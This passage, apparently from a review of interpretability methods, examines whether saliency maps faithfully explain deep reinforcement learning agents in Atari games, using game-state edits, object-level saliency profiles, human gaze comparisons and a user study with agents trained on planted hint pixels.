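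The weights can also be randomized one stream at a time. Randomizing the value stream's own layers should change the value map and leave the advantage map unchanged, since the streams share only the convolutional filters. Randomizing those filters should change both maps. If the value map stayed bright at the horizon after the value stream's own layers were randomized, that brightness would come from the filters or the picture rather than from what the value stream had learned.

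Neither test would reveal much about the faint advantage map on an open road. The centred advantage there is near zero even with the complete screen visible, so uncovering pixels can restore almost nothing. Huber and colleagues' averages have a similar limitation because they didn't rescale the advantages, which gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters a great deal. Testing whether the advantage stream ignores an empty road would require adding an object to the road.

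## Changing the game to test what a map suggests

A researcher can add a car to an Enduro road by painting it into the frames the network receives, much as saliency methods blur or cover a patch. The researcher can also put the car into the game's memory, so that the game draws it, moves it and slows the player after a collision. Painting the car shows how the network's outputs respond to a picture. Putting it into the game also shows whether the agent steers around it and how much reward follows.

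### Pictures and game states

Atrey and colleagues describe the agent and the game as a loop. The game holds a state, such as the positions of the cars and the score, and draws a picture from it. The network turns the picture into outputs, the outputs determine an action, and the action changes the state. Saliency methods alter the picture after the game has drawn it. This often creates a picture that no state of the game would produce, and the network's output for such a picture may mean little. If an experimenter changes the state instead, the game draws the new picture from the changed state.

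Only some changes of state make good tests. Atrey and colleagues call a change "semantics-preserving" if it alters the state but keeps the concept in question. For example, the wall in Breakout still has a tunnel after it is mirrored. They call a change "fat-hand" if it also alters something else that matters, as teleporting the player would. In Enduro, moving the player's car sideways out of a rival's way would be a fat-hand change, because it also changes the car's distance from the roadside.

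In symbols, the three-part claim that Atrey and colleagues recommend is

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in B

where X is a set of concepts, R a representation and B a behaviour. For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle so that the ball flies towards it. What the agent has learned stays fixed after training. Atrey and colleagues therefore expect the saliency on X to stay much the same when they change the state in a way that preserves the concept.

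That expectation is a little too strong. A gradient can change from state to state even when the output depends on the same object throughout, as the saturated unit in an earlier example shows. If saliency fails to follow a concept, that is evidence against using the map as a sign of the concept, but less clearly evidence that the agent hasn't learned it.

### Three experiments in Breakout and Amidar

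Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, and ran them in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set every part of the state. They made gradient, blur and object-masking maps. For the object-masking maps, they covered an object with the background colour and recorded how the output changed. They measured an object's saliency by averaging the map's values over a box around the object.

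In Breakout, the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so a bright tunnel in one place doesn't show that the agent has a general notion of tunnels.

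The result is plausible for this kind of network. Its convolutional filters respond to a shape the same way anywhere on the screen, but the layers after them have separate weights for each position. An agent that had usually dug on one side might therefore learn little about tunnels on the other. But Atrey and colleagues didn't report how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnel, so they tested the link between X and R more directly than they tested the behaviour B.

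In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This may have been because the agent used the score to look up its next move, since the game always unfolds in the same way after the same actions. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 time steps, with 50 runs of each, and compared the reward and the saliency of the score with those of unaltered play. The table gives the correlation between the changes in reward and saliency.

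| Displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. The paper's text says that only one of the object-masking correlations is statistically significant, but by the p-values in its table, three of the four are, all but the one for the fixed score (p = 0.20). The three gradient correlations are also significant.

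The correlations are still weak. The largest, 0.286, corresponds to about 8% of the variation, and the p-values overstate the certainty of the results because their calculation assumes that successive moments of play are independent. The paper's main conclusion therefore holds in a milder form, namely that the saliency of the score poorly predicted how the agent would perform when the score changed.

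The maps correctly marked the score, since changing it changed how the agent played, but they couldn't show which changes would do harm. This matters for Enduro, where Wang and colleagues' value map was bright on the score, because in Amidar the displayed number affected the agent's actions and not just its estimate of future reward. In a dueling network, such an effect would have to pass through the advantage stream.

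The third experiment is the closest to the Enduro claim. Viewers had the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames of play, and then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. They report no correlation in either case, but their tables are less uniform:

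| | Correlation with distance in ordinary play | Correlation after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

For the blur maps, all five correlations in ordinary play were negative and highly significant, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter, as viewers had thought. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations was distinguishable from zero. The samples were smaller, which makes a weak effect harder to detect, but the results suggest that distance itself had little influence. Enemies may have been brighter because of something that accompanies nearness in ordinary play, such as the part of the maze where they meet the player. The correlations of zero for gradient maps are hard to interpret because the table also gives each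 a p-value of zero, which is impossible for a correlation of zero.

Wang and colleagues make the same kind of claim about the advantage stream, that cars become salient when they are immediately ahead. A near car in Enduro is also larger, lower on the screen and closer to the player's car. Watching more videos wouldn't separate these properties from the danger of a collision, but moving a car across the road at the same distance would change the danger without changing the car's size.

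Two of the tests in Atrey and colleagues' survey measured behaviour directly. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from saliency maps that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent passed by without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left edge, where its usual strategy began, and failed to clear the screen. In both cases, the agent's behaviour in the altered game supported a hypothesis drawn from the map, so no second map was needed.

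### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Maps of agents that play Pong often mark all three moving objects: the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle. A viewer can easily explain this by saying that the agent watches the ball to return it and the opponent to hit the ball past it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the opponent's paddle had another use.

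They discovered this with an agent whose decisions people can read. It lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as vertical distances, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so an agent can put its own paddle in the right place by copying the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6% between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

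During training, an agent earns almost the same reward whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. The paddle may even be the more dependable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen. Following the paddle is a shortcut that works as long as the opponent keeps following the ball.

To test whether ordinary convolutional networks also used the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. Their convolutional agents averaged 16.4 in the ordinary game but fell to about the level of random play (−20.7) when the opponent was hidden. The paper charts this drop but gives no exact figure. Agents trained by deep Q-learning failed similarly.

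Freezing the opponent is a smaller change, because its paddle remains in view. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it. The original program isn't public, so *HackAtari* alters the console's memory while the game runs. Two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one has no effect, since the game replaces it at the next step, but overwriting the other keeps the paddle where it is. While the ball flies towards the agent, the height of the opponent's paddle therefore no longer indicates the ball's current height.

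The score of agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic method, fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Games are played to 21, so the agents went from winning about 21–5 to losing about 21–8. Random play scored −20.1 in the same version, so the agents still returned some balls, either because they made some use of the ball or because an outdated cue is sometimes close enough.

The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did influence the agent's choices. The mistake was in viewers' explanation of why it was highlighted. Delfosse and colleagues treat the result as a reason to doubt how faithful such maps are. That goes further than the experiment supports, because hiding the opponent tested the explanation rather than the ranking of pixels.

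The shortcut of copying the opponent doesn't explain every Pong map. In the map for Greydanus and colleagues' agent, almost nothing but the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached. If the agent had been copying the opponent, the opponent should have been bright too, so the agent may have played another way, such as by repeating memorised moves.

### Easier games and lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 17 games with 32 variations. They chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames in most cases, and each played 30 episodes of every version. The study covered several Q-learning agents and two actor-critic methods, PPO and IMPALA, but no dueling network.

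For comparison, 160 people played 15 of the games online. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The researchers dropped participants who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left 128. The table shows scores before and after the change in five of the games.

| Change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA | People |
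|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

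People improved in 13 of the 15 games and did worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Every type of agent lost much of its performance across the set. IMPALA held up best among the networks that learn from pixels and stayed above expert players on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 games.

Blüml and colleagues express each result as a relative change, after subtracting what random play would score:

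change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. The deep Q-network's change is therefore (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or −86%, and IMPALA's is −10%. People's average rose by only three points, but their change is about +55% because they started so close to random play.

After the change to Pong, the deep Q-network and PPO scored −15 and people scored −12, so agents that had been far better than these players became about as bad as them. The experiment shows that the agents lost a skill that depended on the opponent's movements, but not that people with half an hour of practice had an equally good skill and kept it.

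The study's design may also have given the human players a slight advantage. They always played the variation last, when they had the most practice. Freeway players were also told, on an information page, that all the cars had stopped, a hint no agent received. These advantages can't account for a fall from 391 to 4 in Breakout, but they could explain some of the smaller human gains.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar scene

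A lower score in an altered game isn't enough to show that the agent relies on a shortcut. The network wasn't trained on a motionless opponent or a red ball, and it may produce poor outputs for any picture outside its training, whatever cues it normally uses. Editing the game state ensures that the game could draw the pictures, but they may still be new to the agent.

Earlier studies had made games harder, so a lower score might have meant only that the new task was more difficult. Blüml and colleagues chose different changes, and people kept or improved their scores on the changed games, which suggests that the tasks had become no harder. The researchers therefore attribute the agents' lower scores to agents choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

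This answer addresses difficulty but not unfamiliarity. A change that is trivial for a person, who has seen balls of every colour, can still take a network far from anything it was trained on. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels cut the deep Q-network's score by nearly nine tenths. It is hard to name a shortcut that would explain this drop, so a general sensitivity to exact positions seems more likely. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red severely reduced the scores of the deep Q-network and PPO, while turning all the bricks red lowered neither score. The networks receive grey frames, so they may have failed to recognise the paddle or ball in a different shade.

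In Kangaroo, the score drops to zero for a simpler reason, which is that the agents have no practice at climbing. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, they have nothing to punch. In *HackAtari*, even PPO agents trained from the start on a version without these dangers scored zero. The agents had learned a strategy that works for collecting points but not for reaching the joey, so the drop doesn't show that they misread the screen.

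Pong offers much better evidence of a shortcut, because several results agree:

- The readable agent's decision tree used the opponent's paddle, so the hypothesis didn't depend on the drop in score.
- When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues removed the opponent from that agent's list of objects and trained it again, it could play both the ordinary game and the version with a hidden opponent. The ball alone is enough to play well.
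- PPO agents trained on the version with a frozen opponent reached 18.1, so convolutional networks can learn it from pixels.
- IMPALA lost only three points when the opponent froze. An agent that received masks of the objects instead of the full picture fell from 18 to 12, while ordinary PPO fell to −15.

Retraining shows that a network can solve the altered game, but not why the original network failed in it. The other agents' small losses are more informative. A frozen opponent was just as new to them, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough to ruin an agent's play, although some networks may handle it better than others.

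A control that changes the opponent's shade or height while it keeps following the ball would strengthen the case. If the agents play well against this unfamiliar opponent but fail against a frozen one, they must need the opponent's movement. Another option is to draw the opponent's paddle ten pixels too high. Agents that copy its position should then place their own paddles too high by a similar distance, whereas confusion alone would give them no reason to miss in that direction.

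### A test for the Enduro maps

Blüml and colleagues' catalogue describes variations for 32 games, but not Enduro. The closest is Freeway, where the player also has to avoid cars, but crosses the road on foot instead of overtaking them. The Enduro test below is an illustrative design, and its expected results are predictions.

The researcher saves a moment of play on a clear stretch of road, makes two copies, and changes one thing in the game's memory in one of them. Both copies run for a few frames with the same actions, so that all four frames in the network's stack are consistent. The researcher then compares the value V and the action gap between the copies. The table lists the results to expect if the dueling paper's caption is right that the advantage stream responds only to cars immediately in front, along with a result that would favour another reading.

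| Change | V under the caption's reading | Action gap under the caption's reading | Result that favours another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove distant cars | Changes | Hardly changes | V stays the same: the horizon is bright because of scenery |
| Alter the car counter on the screen | May change | Hardly changes | The gap or the greedy action changes: the advantage stream uses the counter |
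| Add a car close ahead in the player's path | Probably falls | Widens | Neither changes: the agent doesn't recognise the car |
| Add the same car in a neighbouring lane | May change | Hardly changes if the best actions keep clear of it | The agent swerves as if the car were in its path: it responds to any large shape nearby |

The prediction about distant cars comes from the paper's explanation of the bright horizon, not from the caption. It doesn't specify whether removing a car should raise or lower V. If distant cars raise V because passing them earns points, removing one that the agent would have passed a hundred decisions later should lower V by about 0.37, with γ at 0.99 and nothing else changed. If the agent would probably have hit the car, removing it should raise V. The researcher can continue the original and altered games many times each, compare their average rewards, and check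 whether V moved in the same direction. Painting the car out of the picture wouldn't allow this comparison, because the car would still be in the game.

Testing the counter takes two separate changes. Changing only the displayed digits leaves the game's future rewards unchanged, so any effect comes from how the network processes the display. Changing the number in memory also changes how many cars the player still has to pass. If the true number drops from 150 to 3, a network that uses the counter's value should lower V sharply because little of the day's reward remains, whereas one that only responds to bright pixels should not lower V more for 3 than for 149. Covering the counter with a dark patch is a less useful test because the game never shows such a panel, so a change in V might reflect only the unfamiliar image.

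The car in a neighbouring lane tests the word "only" and the phrase "so as to avoid collisions" in the caption. If the agent is trying to avoid collisions, the advantage of steering towards that car should fall, but the advantage of going straight should not. The action gap can miss this change. If the two best actions are going straight and steering away from the car, the gap stays the same even when steering towards it becomes much worse. If steering towards the car was previously the second-best action, the gap widens because that action has become worse. The researcher should therefore record all nine centred advantages, which also avoid the undetermined term in the raw advantage stream.

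Adding a car to the player's path mainly checks that the method works. Almost any competent agent should respond to the car, and the response wouldn't settle whether the advantage stream had been using the empty road before the car was added.

Most of these scenes occur in ordinary play. An Enduro agent has often seen an empty horizon and a rival to one side, so the objection about unfamiliar scenes is weaker here than for a frozen opponent in Pong. The counter is a partial exception because the number of cars left is correlated with the time of day, so a replacement number should be one the agent has seen in similar light.

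"Hardly changes" also needs a scale. Values are usually much larger than action gaps, as the Seaquest figures showed, so a change of 0.05 could be negligible in V but large enough in the advantages to reverse the choice of action. One could compare each change with how much the same quantity normally varies between successive decisions on a clear road, and count how often the greedy action changes. Repeating the test on several hundred saved moments and a few separately trained networks would show whether the pattern is typical. Running it on a single-stream network, with the average of its Q-values in place of V, would show whether the division between distant and nearby cars depends on having two streams.

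## Measuring saliency over training and across many agents

If researchers know which pixels belong to which object, they can add up the saliency on each object and reduce a heatmap to a few numbers. They can then average these numbers over many frames, track them through training and compare them between agents. The averages don't depend on which frame someone picks for a figure, though they still depend on the saliency method.

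### Breakout objects through training

Lapuschkin and colleagues measured saliency over training for deep Q-networks learning Breakout. They trained six networks and saved each one 200 times, once every 100,000 updates. They then recorded a fully trained network playing and used 500 early and 500 late frames as test images for all the saved networks. Because every network received the same images, any change in the maps had to come from the weights.

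They made relevance maps for the chosen action and measured the relevance on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared pixels in the outermost columns of the wall. An object's score is

r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

A ball that covers 1% of the frame and receives 8% of the relevance has a score of 8, while an object whose share of the relevance equals its share of the frame has a score of 1. Dividing by the frame's total relevance matters because better-trained networks predict higher Q-values, which give every object more relevance.

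The ball's score rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle's followed a few saves later. The tunnel's score began to rise after 40 to 50 saves and levelled off at about the 80th save. A smaller network with only one fully connected layer soon had high relevance on the ball and paddle but never on the tunnel, and it returned the ball only about three times in four. This makes it less likely that the tunnel was bright merely because of how it looks.

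When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with gradient maps, the tunnel didn't stand out in any of the six networks. The gradient was also stronger around the ball than on it. They interpret the stronger areas as the places where the ball would have to be to change the Q-values most. The Enduro maps are gradient maps too, so a bright patch of road may mark a place where a car would matter, even if no car is there.

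The disagreement about the tunnel doesn't show which method is right. Cleared bricks are black, and black pixels would normally receive no relevance, so the researchers used a special rule for the first layer. The rule ignores brightness and spreads each filter's relevance over a window of 8 by 8 pixels. The window is wider than a brick, so some of the relevance assigned to the tunnel may belong to the bricks beside it.

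They also measured how much the choice of action mattered, using the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, divided by the highest. Early in training, this number fluctuated without a clear pattern. In the fully trained network, it stayed close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to respond. Wang and colleagues similarly assumed that the choice of action in Enduro matters only at certain moments. The Breakout result supports this assumption without relying on a saliency map, though it comes from a different game and a single-stream network.

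### Comparison with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained 540 PPO agents on six games, not including Enduro, and compared their saliency maps with human gaze. Agents often reach situations that good players avoid, and many of their frames therefore have no gaze recordings, so the researchers trained a network on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562 in recordings it hadn't been trained on. The researchers made the agents' maps by blurring, and used 100 frames from each game for the main comparison.

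The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 afterwards. Maps from agents that differed only in their random seed correlated far more strongly with one another, at 0.924. This makes a published map less likely to be a fluke of one network, at least for blur maps of PPO agents, although some of the agreement probably comes from the frames themselves.

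During training, the saliency maps' similarity to gaze correlated with game score, with an average correlation of 0.813. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because both tend to rise as training proceeds. Among finished agents trained with other algorithms, the correlation was 0.631.

The discount factor γ affected which objects were salient. In Breakout, saliency was high mainly on the ball for agents trained with γ = 0.9, and on the number of lives left for those trained with γ = 0.9999. In Seaquest, raising γ above 0.9 made the oxygen bar more salient. The score is bright in Wang and colleagues' value map, which fits this pattern because a status display can help predict distant rewards. But Guo and colleagues mapped the policy, so status displays can also be salient in a map of action choice.

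A saliency map's resemblance to human gaze is weak evidence that it is faithful to the network. An untrained network already reached more than half the final correlation with gaze. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* included a simpler comparison, a fixed blob in the centre of the screen. In Enduro, the blob, which contains no information about any network, scored 5.05 for agreement with predicted gaze, on a scale where random placement scores 1. A map of the features that predict people's actions scored 3.36.

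An accurate saliency map may also differ from human gaze for good reason. The same study trained dueling networks that received only the 16% of the image where people were most likely to look. Averaged over six games including Enduro, they scored 0.52 on a scale where random play is 0 and a network with the whole image is 1. People can remember a car or see it in their peripheral vision, but these networks had no access to the removed pixels. Networks restricted to features that predict human actions scored 1.10, which was not significantly different from the score with the whole image.

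Guo and colleagues found that in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest the agents' maps resembled gaze more closely just before the agents lost a life. They suggest that the agents were sensitive to the right objects but chose the wrong action. This explanation assumes that the maps are faithful, so it isn't evidence that they are.

### A profile of objects

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Charlotte Beylier and four co-authors, combines measurements of saliency with tests of behaviour. Beylier's team summarised each agent's maps in an object profile, which they computed as follows:

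1. They passed the network's output back to the 512 units of its last hidden layer, giving each unit k a relevance Rₖ.
2. They kept the smallest set of units, S, that held at least 90% of the total.
3. For each of these units, they passed a relevance of 1 back to the pixels and added up the part that landed on object j. The sum is Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾.
4. They multiplied this by Rₖ, added the results over the units, and averaged over N labelled inputs.

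In symbols, the profile of object j is

h(j) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over the inputs and k over the units in S. Suppose two units have relevances of 6 and 3. The first passes half its relevance to the ball and a fifth to the bricks, and the second passes a tenth to the ball and three fifths to the bricks. The ball then receives 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3, and the bricks receive 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0. If these are the only labelled objects, their shares are 52% and 48%.

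The team used 50 inputs for each game, each a stack of four frames, and kept them fixed throughout training. They took the positions of moving objects from the console's memory. Every input had to show all the objects without overlap.

An earlier version of the profile averaged the relevance over an object's pixels (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*). The newer version sums it, so large objects tend to get larger shares. Two agents' shares for the bricks are comparable because both agents received the same images, but a larger share for the bricks than for the ball doesn't mean that each brick pixel matters more.

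### Recoloured bricks

The team trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN (the deep Q-network) and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of just their average.

In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle in all four kinds of agent, before the agents' scores improved much. Later in training, it returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN but not in the other two. The team then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the change in reward as a fraction of the original reward, where −1 means the agent earned nothing. The figures are approximate.

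| | Final share on bricks | Score in ordinary game | Change after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 60% | 200 | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | close to −1 |
| A2C | 20% | 400 | 0 |
| PPO | 20% | 400 | 0 |

QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had similar scores, so QR-DQN's failure could not have been predicted from the score alone. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This control weakens the objection that the altered picture was simply unfamiliar.

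DQN and QR-DQN played much worse when the remaining bricks were recoloured, so the recolouring must have changed the differences between their Q-values for different actions. If the networks had used the bricks only to estimate how much reward was left, recolouring them would have shifted all the Q-values together and left the agents' play unchanged.

Another experiment varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past moments from which DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly. With buffers of 100,000 moments or more, the share of saliency on the bricks rose to about 60%. In DQN, smaller buffers lowered it to around 25% and made the agents more resistant to recolouring. Because the algorithm stayed the same, the link between the saliency profile and sensitivity to recolouring doesn't rest only on comparing four different methods. However, the team trained only three agents for each buffer size,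 and the effect was less clear in QR-DQN.

These experiments are the strongest response so far to the claim by Atrey and colleagues that saliency maps can only suggest hypotheses. The profile distinguished the agents that would fail from those that would not, and identified the object whose alteration would cause the failures. Still, the persuasive evidence comes from changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues advise.

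The link may not hold for every change of colour. Blüml and colleagues' deep Q-network kept its score when all the bricks turned red. The result may depend on the shade of grey the network receives, and the two groups also trained their agents differently. A large share of saliency on the bricks therefore shows where an agent might be vulnerable, but does not predict which changes to the bricks will lower its score.

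In all four games, the profiles of agents trained with the same algorithm were more alike than those of agents trained with different ones. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, where 1 means complete separation. The team counted an algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm, so these differences may not come from the learning rule alone.

### Pong with two balls

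To test the influence of reward, the team built three versions of Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each. One version had a single ball. Another added a second ball that carried no reward. In the last version, agents gained a point for returning the second ball and lost a point for missing it.

Agents with an unrewarded second ball had more relevance on the original ball, while agents with a rewarded second ball had more on the second ball. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate, at 0.97 on the same scale. The second balls differed in more than reward, because the rewarded one also passed through the opponent's paddle while the unrewarded one bounced off it.

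The team then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents usually went for the ball with the larger share of relevance. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still had some relevance on it and sometimes chose it, so the profile reflected a habit that didn't help them score. The pattern was the same in new agents trained with the ball colours swapped.

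This experiment connects saliency with behaviour less directly than the brick test does. Reward can change both the profile and the choice of ball, so agreement between them doesn't show that the profile measures what causes the choice.

### Other saliency methods and object size

The team repeated the main comparisons with gradient maps, blurring and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly noisy copies of an image. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN strongly preferred the bricks under every method. In the two-ball games, the preferred ball also stayed the same, though the difference was clearest with relevance propagation.

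The amounts of saliency were less consistent across methods. SmoothGrad put more weight on the bricks in A2C and PPO than the other methods did. In the custom Pong games, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the usual profile leaves out. They also put more weight on the agent's displayed score. The team suspects that saliency from a paddle near the top of the screen spread onto the digits, which could happen to any region next to a moving object.

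Agreement was also weaker in an experiment with a simulated human arm that had to press buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons had significantly more relevance on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

An object's size can change its share of relevance before the network learns anything. When the team doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball received a much larger share even in untrained networks. In Enduro, a near car could gain relevance just by covering more pixels.

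Larger samples don't solve the fidelity problem either. Maier and colleagues make this point about a 2019 project that compared trained agents on a large scale but left open how to validate explanations of them. If a saliency method has a consistent bias, the bias will remain in an average of a thousand maps.

### What the profile leaves out

Researchers have to choose in advance which objects to label, and a cue without a label can't appear in the results. Distances and speeds are particularly hard to label, although a driver needs both. Software can now do some of the labelling. *OGAM* (2026), which measures how robots that follow written instructions divide their attention among objects, takes outlines from the simulator and suggests using an image-segmentation model for real robots. Such a model could outline Enduro's cars, but someone would have to check its outlines in the night scenes.

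The choice of layer is a more serious limitation for the Enduro claim. The team traced relevance to the pixels from a layer that the actor and critic share in the A2C and PPO agents, so the profile can't separate what matters for estimating value from what matters for choosing an action.

The profile also averages over frames, so it can't show whether saliency changes when a car comes close, as Wang and colleagues claimed. Two advantage streams could have the same average share of saliency on cars even if one responded to them all the time and the other only before a collision.

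Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, measured this kind of change in driving agents. They compared agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, and recorded how much weight an attention layer gave to other road users at each moment. They then correlated collision risk with attention within each of 31 recorded traffic scenes where the risk varied. The average correlation was 0.291 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442) for the agent with the fullest reward. Pooling the moments from all 50 scenes gave only 0.088, because some scenes had higher risk or attention throughout.

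In the 16 scenes with the strongest link, the share of attention on other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The rise would be smaller in a typical scene, because these scenes were selected for the strength of the link. Even when no collision threatened, the agent gave other road users some attention, and more than an agent without a penalty for getting close to them did. These figures are attention weights from one trained network for each reward, so they measure what the layer passed on, not what the driving decision depended on.

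### Profiles for the two dueling streams

A dueling network suits this kind of measurement well because each stream has its own hidden layer of 512 units. A researcher could compute one profile from the value output and another from the centred advantage. To compute the advantage profile, the researcher would subtract the average of the nine actions' outgoing weights from the chosen action's weights before passing relevance back. This removes the undetermined part that all nine raw advantages share.

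The frames would need to show open roads, distant cars, cars immediately ahead and cars in neighbouring lanes, all in similar light. The rule that every object must appear in every frame would exclude open roads, where Wang and colleagues reported a faint advantage map. The patch of road ahead therefore needs its own label, whether or not it contains a car.

In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on 16 games at several image resolutions. Sharper images helped most where agents had to detect small or distant objects, and the policy's gradient saliency became more localised. In an 84 by 84 image, a car at Enduro's horizon covers only a few pixels, so its saliency can easily spill into the mountains behind it, which would make the two difficult to separate.

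To correct for the size of nearby cars, the researcher could divide saliency by area, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and compare each trained network with its own untrained version. Saving copies of ten or more dueling networks throughout training would show whether the two streams regularly come to differ, and when. An equal number of single-stream networks would again serve as the control.

Each region's share of the saliency can't show whether the advantage map fades on an open road. If the road edges and the patch ahead each have a saliency of 0.1 on an open road and 5 behind a car, each has half the total in both cases, although the map is fifty times brighter behind the car. The study would also have to report the amount of saliency, on a fixed scale for each stream. Relevance propagation is unsuitable for this because it makes the advantage stream's maps faint by construction when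 the choice of action hardly matters. Gradients or blurring would be a fairer test, with the correlation between saliency and distance to the nearest car calculated separately for each game.

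## Whether saliency maps help people judge an agent

A saliency map can be perfectly faithful to a network and still mislead a viewer about the agent. Several research groups have therefore shown people maps, asked them how an agent plays, and compared their answers with answers given without maps. None of the experiments below used Enduro, but their viewers also had to work out why a region was bright.

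### Hints planted on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw. They added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame and lit one to mark the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which an agent could do by reading the hint without learning anything about the ball. They trained control agents the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to use the game itself.

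After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the control agents from the others by watching them play. The blur maps showed a clear difference between the two groups in all three games tested. The control agents' frames also contained hint pixels, so the pixels' appearance alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each viewing, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

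| | Hint-reliant agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students choosing the control agent rose from 11 to 18, while 13 still didn't choose it. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. But students who switched generally cited the first agent's focus on "the green dots", so the maps probably caused most of the change.

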